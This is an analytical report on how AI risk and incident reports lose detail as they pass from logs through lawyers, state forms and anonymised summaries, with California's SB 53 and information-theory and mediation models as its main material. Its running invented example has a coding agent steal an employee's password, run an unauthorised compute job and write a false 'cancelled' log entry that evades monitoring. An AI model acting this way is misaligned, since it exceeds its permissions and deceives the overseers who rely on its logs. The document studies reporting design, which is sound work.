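# Information loss when AI risk reports pass through layers of aggregation

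## How AI risk reports reach regulators, and where detail is lost

AI risk reporting is how companies that build AI systems tell governments, and sometimes the public, what those systems can do and what has gone wrong with them. The practice is new. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots and coding assistants. New York follows in 2027. The California and New York laws cover only the handful of companies that develop "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

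Governments want these reports because developers hold information that nobody else has. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) start from that imbalance in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, and Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned publicly that advanced AI could pose biosecurity risks. The evidence came from internal studies with domain experts and was still not public two years later, so legislators had no way to check the warning.

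A duty to report closes that gap only if the detail reaches the final reader. Information from the developer's records passes through the developer's own staff and then through intermediaries, which may be industry associations, outside assessors or receiving agencies. Fidelity is the extent to which readers of the final report can still answer the questions they could have answered from the original record.

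### Incident reports and capability reports

An incident report describes a specific event in which an AI system caused harm, could have caused it, or escaped its operator's controls. A capability report describes what a model can do, or the risk it poses, whether or not anything has gone wrong. California runs one web portal for both. According to the state Office of Emergency Services' page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers and members of the public can report "critical safety incidents" through the portal, and large developers use it to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They submit these summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

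Capability reports also include the test results that developers and outside evaluators publish when a model is released. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) say readers of these results should know how long the outside testers had access, whether the developer paid them, and whether it limited what they could disclose. Without those facts, a reader may mistake limited testing for evidence that the model is safe.

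An event triggers an incident report, so the developer has less say over its subject, as Gailmard and colleagues point out when they compare event reports with periodic self-assessments. The writer of a capability report chooses what to test and what to stress. The developer still has some discretion over incident reports, though, because somebody at the company has to decide whether an event counts as an incident.

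Receivers also want incident reports to learn how to prevent the same failure elsewhere and to hold whoever caused harm accountable, but these purposes conflict. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists both early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of its reporting duty. Wei and Heim looked at nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that systems serving both aims are rare, because people who fear a fine tend not to report their mistakes voluntarily.

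### One invented incident, from the logs to the legislature

Suppose a developer uses its newest model as a coding agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, on the company's research cluster. One night the agent needs more computing time than its permissions allow. It finds an employee's password in a configuration file, starts a job on machines it isn't authorized to use, and writes in the activity log that it has cancelled the job. The company's monitoring software reads that log and raises no alarm. The job runs for 41 minutes. An engineer notices it the next morning because the computing bill looks wrong. The agent had tried the same thing twice earlier that week with expired passwords and failed.

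The system logs are granular data, meaning they record each event separately. They include every command with its timestamp, the model version and both failed attempts, spread over thousands of lines that no outsider would read.

The engineer condenses the logs into a one-page note. She leaves out the exact commands but adds how the company found out and a guess that a recent change in training had pushed the model to finish tasks at any cost. She could add these details because she had other sources; a summary drawn from the logs alone could not contain more information about the event than the logs do.

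Then a lawyer reads the note. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how different regimes define and record AI incidents, quotes the relevant California definition. The definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The lawyer decides that the successful attempt meets it. She strikes out the two failed attempts, which the law does not cover, and the guess about training, which a plaintiff could quote in court.

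The lawyer is invented, but lawyers have behaved similarly after cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. It found that lawyers for hacked companies frequently refuse to give regulators anything in writing, and increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. Those companies were not AI developers, but the motive of protecting legal privilege carries over easily enough. A 2026 guide from the law firm Debevoise, *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, still warns that sharing a privileged incident report with an outsider such as an insurer can forfeit its protection in court.

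The company next fills in the state's form, which has four items in the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The company writes two sentences. From 2027, the agency will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). In the agency's report, the incident might become part of a line reading "deception of developer controls: 3 incidents". A member of a legislative committee who reads that line learns that such incidents happen, but not whether one company had all three or whether anyone's monitoring caught them.

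| Fact | Logs | Engineer's note | After legal review | State form | Agency summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact commands and times | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Two failed attempts | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Suspected cause | no | yes | no | no | no |
| How the company found out | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model version | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Developer's name | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
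| False log entry | yes | yes | yes | yes | only as a category |

### Six kinds of loss

*The event falls below the reporting threshold.* A threshold is the condition an event must meet before anyone has to report it. The agent's failed attempts are near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not, and near misses usually make up most events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A threshold set at serious harm would therefore exclude nearly all of them. Companies can also exploit thresholds. Some American states once exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies then did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

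*Some forms have no field for a relevant detail.* California's four reporting items do not include the model version. A company could volunteer the version in the short statement, but nothing prompts it to do so. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template has fields for software versions. A proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, would add the model's technical documentation.

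Someone shortens the engineer's page to two sentences and leaves out the bill that exposed the agent. They were only trying to save space, but the bill would have shown a regulator that the monitoring had failed.

De-identification removes details that would reveal who made a report or whom it concerns. It also removes the link between reports, so readers can't tell whether three incidents happened at one company or at three. The small number of frontier developers makes this loss of information worse, because almost any technical detail may reveal the source of a report. An agency that promises anonymity will therefore be tempted to remove technical details as well as names.

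Aggregation combines several reports into counts, categories or a joint summary. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show that a raw count can mean little because it mixes people's readiness to report with how widely they use a system and how often it does harm. They searched the public AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some entries described a single person and others a whole population of users, so the total of twelve was correct but nearly useless as a measure of harm, which was somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

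*Someone delays or withholds the report.* California allows developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. If another developer gives its agent the same permissions as the agent in the report during that time, the report comes too late to help that developer. Redaction, which removes chosen passages before a report is passed on, is a form of withholding rather than shortening, because the person redacting has read the passage and decided that the next reader should not see it.

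### Three reasons for a missing fact

The state's form does not include the suspected cause of the hypothetical incident. The agency cannot tell from the form whether nobody knew the cause yet, nobody asked for it, or someone withheld it. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and the wrong remedy would do little to help.

Often nobody knows the details that a report leaves out. Automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Downstream effects are even harder to see, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that they may be invisible to the companies that run the agent. Fining a company will not produce information that nobody has, but better monitoring or a second report might. The European Commission's template allows for later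 reporting. The first filing covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the definitive root cause can wait for the final one.

When a detail is missing because nobody asked for it, the agency can add a field to the form or lower the reporting threshold. A field for the model version is easy to add and fill in. Other fields, such as the number of people harmed, are hard to fill in during the first days after an incident, and people will guess if they have to provide too much at once.

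Getting people to report facts they would otherwise withhold requires protecting them, penalizing silence, or both. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The Commission has taken a small step toward such protection. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California relies on penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which also apply to false and misleading statements.

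An agency can make the blanks easier to tell apart. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that has the reporter mark the dates and the scale of the harm as known, estimated or unknown. A company that ticks "unknown" when the answer is in an engineer's note has made a false statement, which is much riskier than leaving the field blank.

### Why anyone would want the filtering

Some of the filtering protects the developer, because technical detail can reveal trade secrets and a candid account can cause it to lose a lawsuit. Filtering also protects other people when it removes details that attackers could use, such as exactly how the agent got the password.

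Bommasani and colleagues accept these worries but think developers overstate them. Publishing information that competitors already have does a developer little harm, and a developer can give sensitive commercial information to a government that keeps it secret. They would publish general accounts of a risk but give the details of a vulnerability first to the people who can fix it. If they are right, secrecy and security are good reasons to filter what an agency publishes, but much weaker reasons to filter what it receives.

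Reviewers have limited time to read reports, which is a reason to filter them earlier. Bommasani and colleagues describe past systems whose overly broad criteria risked "drowning signal in noise". They put the estimated cost of running the US cybersecurity agency CISA's mandatory cyber-incident reporting system and reviewing the reports in the billions of dollars over ten years. AI agents that can file reports themselves would increase the volume, so the design in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* includes filters against large numbers of spurious reports.

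The most serious argument for removing names is that it may make developers more willing to report, and to report fully. A developer that reports a problem looks worse than a rival that stays silent. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) called this a classic collective action problem and suggested anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party. If anonymity brings in reports that would otherwise not be made, regulators know more in total, but protecting reporters' identities may not be enough to get them to take part. When the US railway regulator set up a confidential system for reporting close calls, modelled on a successful one in aviation, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer to AI either, because the developers compete so fiercely.

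### Records that do not add up

Even a complete set of reports may not combine into a meaningful total, because different regimes count different things. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions, which would treat the invented incident differently. It would count in California if the company accepts that it demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. It would not be a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the agent did no serious harm to property, rights or the environment. The definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database accepts a "near harm event", so the case could appear there if somebody made it public. New York, however, has adopted California's definition, dropping an earlier draft that set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious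 injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, it would still be unclear how to count incidents. The agent's three attempts had the same underlying flaw, so they could count as one incident or three, and the survey lists this among its unsolved problems. In the European Union, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on the largest general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to consolidate them.

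Classification schemes also differ, with some sorting incidents by the cause of the failure and others by the resulting harm. The AI Incident Database hosts several such schemes, but its editors have not applied any of them to the whole collection. The Commission's reporting form covers harm to users, while the OECD's framework also includes children, trade unions and businesses.

Sidhu and colleagues worry more about conflicting definitions than about conflicting categories. Definitions fix legal duties, so conflicts cause friction, whereas several classification schemes can usefully describe the same event. That seems right as long as the underlying text survives. An analyst who has the engineer's note can reclassify the incident under any scheme, but she cannot if she has only the agency's count. Reports of events that fell outside the definition never reach her.

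## Why summarising loses information, and when a filter can help

An agency that holds only a count can't work back to the engineer's note, however good its analysts are. The general result behind this comes from information theory and goes by the name of the data-processing inequality. Write X for what happened, Y for the engineer's note and Z for the company's entry on the state form. If whoever fills in the form works only from the note, the three make a chain, X→Y→Z, and

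I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the average amount by which reading Y reduces a reader's uncertainty about X. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a yes/no question that was 50–50 beforehand. In words, a reader cannot learn more about the incident from the form than from the note.

The information that the note and the form together give about the incident equals both I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) and I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The term I(X;Z|Y) is what the form adds for someone who has already read the note, and it is zero because the form came from the note alone. The term I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

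The condition about working only from the note matters because detail lost from a summary can be recovered only from another source, such as an earlier record or another witness, and not by rewriting the summary more carefully. The engineer, for example, had sources besides the logs.

### Small errors over several layers

A yes/no fact, such as whether the company's own monitoring caught the agent, carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely. If each person in the chain gets it wrong 10% of the time, at random, then after one layer the report carries 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) measures the remaining uncertainty. Nearly half the information is lost, even though the report is right 90% of the time.

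After two layers about 0.32 bits are left, and after three about 0.20. By then the answer is wrong 24.4% of the time. (The chance that somebody in the chain slips is a little higher, 27.1%, but two mistakes cancel out.)

Few interesting facts about AI incidents are as likely to be true as false, and when a fact is rare, the same error rate makes a "yes" much harder to trust. Suppose one incident in a hundred involves an agent copying itself to an outside server. If a report is marked "yes" for this after one layer, the answer is true about 8% of the time. After three layers, it is true about 3% of the time, not much better than the 1% a reader would have assumed without the report.

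### Summaries that lose nothing, for one question

Some summaries lose no information about the risk being estimated. Suppose a developer runs its agent on 1,000 tasks, and the agent oversteps its permissions in 12 of them. If every task independently has the same unknown probability p of such a failure, then any particular record with 12 failures has probability p¹²(1−p)⁹⁸⁸, whatever order they came in, so the order adds no information about p. A regulator who wants to estimate p needs only the count, 12 of 1,000, and not the full log.

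Statisticians call a summary T a sufficient statistic for a quantity p if, once you know T, the rest of the data add nothing about p. The data-processing inequality then becomes an equality, I(p;T) = I(p;data), where I is mutual information.

The same summary may be useless for another question. Suppose the developer changed the agent's training halfway through the 1,000 tasks, and all 12 failures happened either before the change or after it. A regulator who has only "12 of 1,000" and no other clue cannot tell which.

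Sufficiency also depends on what we assume about how the failures arise. The invented agent's three attempts weren't independent, and an analyst who saw only a count of such failures would be far too confident about p. Whoever designs a reporting form is guessing in advance what people will want to know and what the failures will look like, and for a technology this new, those guesses will often be wrong.

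Pooling several developers has the same weakness. Here are two years of invented incident counts:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1 | 6 |
| Four other developers together | 16 | 11 |
| Published total | 17 | 17 |

A reader of the published total sees no change, even though A's incidents have gone up sixfold and everyone else's have fallen by almost a third.

A's jump could be bad luck. If its underlying rate had stayed the same, each of its seven incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and six or more would land in the second year in 8 of the 128 possible arrangements, or about 6% of the time. A regulator watching five developers should expect such a false alarm now and then. The jump would therefore be a reason to question A, not to fine it, but a regulator who has only the total can't see the jump and wouldn't know to ask.

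Publishing all 34 incidents separately, with the names removed, wouldn't help, because nobody could tell which ones were A's.

### Why people shade what they pass upward

The mistakes so far have been innocent ones. People inside organisations also have habits and motives that push reports in a particular direction.

One habit is to pass on the conclusion and leave out the evidence. The engineer suspected that a change in training had caused the agent's behaviour. Her manager tells the lawyer that a change in training caused it. The lawyer can't see the evidence, so she can't restore the doubt. James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). It can happen without anyone being dishonest, and it gives a lot of influence to the person who drew the conclusion, because everyone further up has to rely on it.

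The economist Gordon Tullock focused on motives. According to Coyne's *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction*, Tullock started from the premise that a government office has no profit figure to judge people by, so its staff get ahead by impressing their superiors. He compared passing information through such an office to the children's game of whispering a message down a line. An essay on the economics website Econlib quotes Tullock's claim that error grows "exponentially" with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message.

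That can't be literally true of a yes/no fact, because the error rate in the example above levels off at 50%, where the report is no better than a coin toss. The correlation between the report and the truth does shrink exponentially. It is 0.8 after one layer, 0.8² after two and 0.8³ after three. Tullock's practical point, that long chains are bad and complicated messages suffer most, doesn't depend on the exact curve.

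Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, argued that officials "inevitably distort" what they pass up, that the distortions tend to build up from level to level, and that people at the top may get too optimistic a picture. Unlike random errors, flattering ones don't cancel out. If each layer relabels half of the serious incidents as minor and never relabels a minor one as serious, then after three layers one serious incident in eight still has the right label. A regulator who knew this pattern exactly could multiply the count of serious incidents by eight and get roughly the right total, but still couldn't tell which of the "minor" incidents were serious.

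The evidence for these claims is not very good. Downs derived his from assumptions about self-interested officials, and his 1964 paper lists the claims without the supporting argument, which he left for his book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). In 2015, Reitzig and Maciejovsky still noted at the start of *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* that little was known about how hierarchies affect managers' willingness to pass information upward.

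Coyne applies Tullock's argument to the American occupation of Iraq, where the administrator, Paul Bremer, dismissed thousands of members of the former ruling party without consulting people on the ground. The explanation is plausible, but Coyne made it after the fact. He also recounts that Pentagon leaders shut officials from a peace-operations office out of meetings and ignored their memos. That is a different failure from distortion, since the memos seem to have arrived intact.

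The remedies are more useful than the laws. Tullock wanted shorter chains and random checks on subordinates' work. Downs thought senior officials needed duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle layers, even though both look wasteful. According to a second Econlib essay, asking for clarification is also harder in a hierarchy, because the decision-maker isn't talking directly to the experts. All of this fits the data-processing inequality, since a spot check or a direct call gives the top reader information about X that hasn't passed through Y.

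### The case for a filter

Developers choose what to report knowing who will read it, whereas the argument so far has treated the first report as fixed. If a filter makes them more forthcoming, the reader might end up better informed even though the filter removes some of what they report.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard economic model of this in 1982. In an AI version, a regulator decides how much freedom to give a new AI model, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The right amount, θ, depends on how safe the model is. The developer knows θ, but the regulator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The regulator chooses a level y and loses (y − θ)². The developer always wants the model to have somewhat more freedom than is right, θ + b, so it loses (y − θ − b)². The developer can send any message without penalty, and the regulator can't check it.

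Suppose the bias b is 1/4 and the regulator hopes developers will answer "low" if θ is below 1/2 and "high" if it is above. It would then choose 1/4 after "low" and 3/4 after "high". A developer with θ = 0.3 wants 0.55, which is closer to 3/4, so it answers "high", as does every developer with θ above 0.25. Knowing this, the regulator reads "high" as θ above 0.25 and adjusts its choices, but then every developer with θ above 0.125 prefers to answer "high". The cutoff keeps halving toward zero, where every developer answers "high" and the regulator learns nothing from the answer.

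The regulator can only pick 1/2 and hope. Its expected loss is 1/12, the variance of a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

Suppose the developer instead reports θ privately to a mediator, who then recommends a level to the regulator. The regulator is free to ignore the recommendation. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) derives the best rule such a mediator could follow. When b is 1/4, the mediator recommends 1/4 if the reported θ is below 1/6. If the reported θ is higher, the mediator recommends 7/12 with probability 9/10 and 1/4 with probability 1/10.

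The scheme works only if the filter deliberately passes on some wrong answers. Without them, a low recommendation would prove that θ was below 1/6, and the regulator would respond by choosing 1/12. A developer with θ = 0.1 wants 0.35, which is closer to 7/12 than to 1/12, so it would lie to get 7/12 and the scheme would fail.

With the random switch, a low recommendation is sometimes given for a much safer model, so the regulator's best response to it rises from 1/12 to 1/4. That is close enough to 0.35 for the developer to tell the truth. A developer with θ = 1/6 wants 5/12, which is halfway between 1/4 and 7/12, so developers with a lower θ prefer the low recommendation and those with a higher θ prefer the high one. The regulator has no reason to disobey either recommendation, because 1/4 and 7/12 are the average values of θ when the recommendation is low and high, respectively.

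The regulator's expected loss falls to b(1−b)/3, which is 1/16, and Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can reduce it further. The developer gains too, because its expected loss under any such scheme is the regulator's loss plus b².

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, under which a filter can't output more information than it receives. The mediator uses one fact from the developer's report, whether θ is above 1/6, which carries about 0.65 bits. Only about 0.42 bits reach the regulator, but without the mediator there would have been no information to pass on. The inequality doesn't limit how much a filter can change what people are willing to report.

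Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, reached the same 1/16 without a mediator, using only an unreliable communication channel. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson, who imagined a message sent by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. In the regulator's case, developers with θ below 1/6 would send nothing, the rest would send a report, and one report in ten would go missing. The regulator could then no longer conclude from silence that a model was dangerous, so a developer with bad news would be willing to stay silent instead of bluffing.

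The noise still causes some loss, because some messages go astray and the regulator, who can't tell which, has to hedge. If developers sorted themselves honestly at 1/6 without any noise, the loss would be about 0.049. With the noise it is 0.0625, which is still below the 0.083 loss when the regulator knows nothing.

### How much the filter is worth

The gain depends heavily on the size of the bias. These figures follow from the two papers' formulas:

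| Developer's bias | Loss with one direct message | Loss with the best mediator | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 3% |
| 1/8 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | none |
| 1/4 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 25% |
| 2/5 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 4% |
| 1/2 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | none |

A mediator helps most when the bias is 1/4, and even then the regulator still has three quarters of the loss it would have had knowing nothing. A developer and regulator who nearly agree can just talk directly, while nothing helps if they disagree strongly enough.

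Goltsman and colleagues also compare the mediator with a longer direct conversation. If the bias is 1/8 or less, two rounds of conversation do as well as the best mediator. At a bias of 1/4, several rounds can convey some information, but no fixed number of rounds does as well as the mediator.

The other option is for the regulator to commit in advance to how it will use a report. The best such rule lets the developer pick any level up to a cap, which is 3/4 when the bias is 1/4, without any randomness. The expected loss is then 1/24, compared with 1/16 under the mediator and 1/12 with no information. So the argument for noise applies to regulators that can't make such a commitment. A legislature can often make it for them by writing it into law.

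Goltsman and colleagues point out that a mediator who only relays or censors the developer's report would be useless in this model, because the developer could do the censoring itself. A mediator helps only by introducing randomness. Most of the filtering in AI reporting is shortening, deleting and adding up, so this result does not justify it.

Removing names has to help in some other way, by making honesty less damaging for the developer, which the model would represent as a smaller bias. If anonymity cut the bias from 1/4 to 1/10, the loss from a single direct message would drop from 0.083 to 0.031, a far larger improvement than any garbling could achieve. Whether anonymity does reduce the bias is an empirical question, though aviation's confidential reporting systems have long relied on the assumption that it does.

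### What real intermediaries get wrong

The mediator in the model is neutral, both sides trust it, and both know the rule it follows. By contrast, an industry association depends on its members for money, and a company's lawyer represents only the company. If the regulator suspects an intermediary of favouring the developer, it will discount what it receives, and some of the benefit will be lost. Intermediaries also tend to decide case by case what to cut, so the regulator can't work out what a missing detail means, as it could if they followed a published rule.

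It is also hard to imagine an agency deliberately randomising a safety report before passing it on. Statistical offices do add random noise to published figures, using a method called differential privacy, but they do it to protect individuals' privacy, not to encourage truthful reporting.

The developer in the model knows θ. Real developers often don't know how safe their models are.

The model also assumes that senders lose nothing by lying. A real regulator may be able to fine a company for false statements or demand the logs. Blume and colleagues discuss work by Navin Kartik and coauthors in which senders lose something by lying, or some readers are credulous. Full disclosure is then possible, provided the quantity the sender reports has no upper limit. Garbling is much less useful to a regulator that can check what it is told.

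For AI, the most doubtful assumption seems to be the shape of the losses. With a squared loss and every θ equally likely, no value is rare and a small error does very little harm. Errors from the garbling even lean towards caution, since some fairly safe models are held back and no model below 1/6 is ever recommended for the higher level. Goltsman and colleagues extended part of the mediation result to a somewhat wider family of distributions, but they kept the squared loss. If one report in a thousand describes an agent that is about to cause a disaster, the harm from scrambling that report does not average out over the other 999.

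### A break-even test

A cruder calculation multiplies the number of reports by the share of content each one keeps. Suppose a regulator would get 20 complete reports a year without protection, and 100 a year with a filter that keeps 30% of each report's content. The filter would then deliver as much content as 100 × 0.3 = 30 complete reports, compared with 20 without it. If the filter kept only 20%, the two amounts would be equal.

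The comparison is probably a bit unfair to the filter. Companies that report without protection are likely to be the ones with the least to hide, so the 80 extra reports may well be the more interesting ones. But if every filtered report keeps the same 30%, the hundredth report does little more than raise the count.

The test breaks down when the important information is a rare detail. Suppose one incident in 50 contains a clue that would let other developers prevent a serious accident. The chance of finding at least one such clue among 20 complete reports is about 33%. If the filter loses details at random, so that each clue has a 30% chance of getting through, the chance with 100 filtered reports is about 45%, which is still better. But if the filter always deletes the field containing the clue, such as the suspected cause, the chance is zero however many reports are filtered.

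## California: from incident report to annual anonymised summary

California's reporting form has no field for the suspected cause of an incident, so the state learns of it only if the company volunteers it. The form comes from Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and took effect the following January. Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code sets out the whole process, from a company's discovery of an incident to a yearly summary for the Legislature.

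### Which events count

A "critical safety incident" is any of four things, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run it.)
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
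3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

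Three of the four parts require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of a very dangerous model but hadn't hurt anyone yet, the developer would not have to report the theft.

The bill was wider in July 2025, when the same committee analysed an earlier version. It then covered any unauthorised access to the weights, any loss of control that damaged property, and any deception of the developer outside a test. By September, legislators had cut the definition back, along with much else, to meet opponents' objections. (One number moved the other way: the July draft had put catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.)

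Under the July wording, the lawyer in the invented incident would have had an easy decision, because the agent wrote a false log entry that fooled the company's monitoring when nobody was testing the agent. Under the law as passed, she had to judge whether 41 minutes of unauthorised computing showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". She decided that it did, but another lawyer could easily decide otherwise, in which case the state would never hear about the incident.

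### What the company sends

The duty to report applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever the company's revenue. The 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident.

The 24-hour warning about an imminent risk of death or serious injury goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police. It need not go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, which receives the ordinary reports. The 15-day report presumably still follows, though the text on Counsel Stack is not entirely clear.

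The form has the four items described earlier, including the "short and plain statement" of what happened. The July draft had no question about internal use. A company that learns more afterwards "may" file an amended report, so if the engineer's suspicion about the training change turned out to be right six weeks later, the company could choose not to report that.

SB 53 also protects employees who tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law's disclosure rules. Such a report could restore details that a lawyer had removed. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed an odd computing bill might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators also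 dropped contractors from the bill's protections.

### What leaves the office

The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers. It "may" also review reports from members of the public, but is not required to. The annual summary covers incidents that the office has reviewed, so a report from the public that the office does not review will not even be counted.

The office or the Attorney General may pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The news site CalMatters (2025) wrote that legislators and the Governor will see the reports, possibly with trade secrets redacted. The statute permits sharing but does not require it, so a committee member might get the full report, a redacted one or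 nothing.

SB 53 exempts incident reports and whistleblowers' reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and residents can't get them.

From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the Governor with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that another law prohibits. This rule is stricter than the one for passing on single reports, which only requires officials to weigh those risks. The Attorney General must produce a similar yearly report on whistleblowers.

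No incident report of this kind seems to have appeared yet. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, lists the first due date as 1 January 2027 and showed no filing in August 2026.

### Summaries of internal use

Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and accidents can happen during this internal use. SB 53 addresses this by requiring developers to send regular summaries of their own risk assessments. The requirement applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

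The office receives only the summary, not the assessment, and only staff with a specific need to know may read it.

The summaries probably aren't passed on any further. They are exempt from records requests, and the annual report is only required to cover incidents. The clause that lets officials send material to the Legislature mentions incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but not these summaries. Under the July draft, developers would have published the assessments on their websites.

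Under this law, the public gets a summary of the risk assessments for a model that a large developer releases, but no information about the risks of an unreleased model that the company's own researchers are using.

### Reporting to Washington instead

The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.

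A developer that wants to use the federal standard instead declares this to the office. After that, meeting the federal standard counts as complying with the state's, and failing to meet it violates California law. The office must cancel the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

This saves companies from writing the same report twice, but California could miss incidents because the office wouldn't receive the reports. If three of five companies switched, the total in the annual report might drop sharply even if the number of incidents didn't fall. To avoid misleading readers, the annual report would have to include the number of companies that had switched, which the law doesn't require.

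For now there is little federal alternative to switch to. In September 2026 Newsom's office complained in *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. A month later, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the White House put an official in charge of designing a process for reporting them. Because a federal guidance document can satisfy the California clause, even a voluntary scheme might qualify if its stated standards were strict enough.

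### Hiding one company among five

Incident reports are hard to anonymise because the law covers only a few, well-known companies. In *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, McKay names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind among them.

Suppose that five companies qualify, A to E, and that the agent in the invented incident belonged to A. Suppose too that the office knows much more than the form requires, and drafts this entry:

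*In March, a coding agent built on a model a few weeks from release, running on chips of the company's own design, used an employee's password to start an unauthorised job and logged it as cancelled. Automated monitoring missed it.*

Anyone who follows the industry knows that only A and B design their own chips, that only A and C released new models in April, and that E has no coding agent. All five use automated monitoring.

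| Identifying details left in the entry | Companies that fit |
|---|---|
| March, close to release, coding agent, own chips | A |
| March, close to release, coding agent | A, C |
| Close to release, coding agent | A, B, C, D |
| Close to release | A, B, C, D, E |

The summary has to leave out the chips, then the month, then the kind of agent. Stopping at the second row wouldn't be enough even if a 50–50 guess were acceptable, because C's staff know that it wasn't C and could therefore tell who it was.

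Identifying one company out of five takes only log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, and here the chips and the month together provide that much. Identifying one hospital out of 5,000 would take about 12.3 bits, so an anonymous hospital report can include far more detail.

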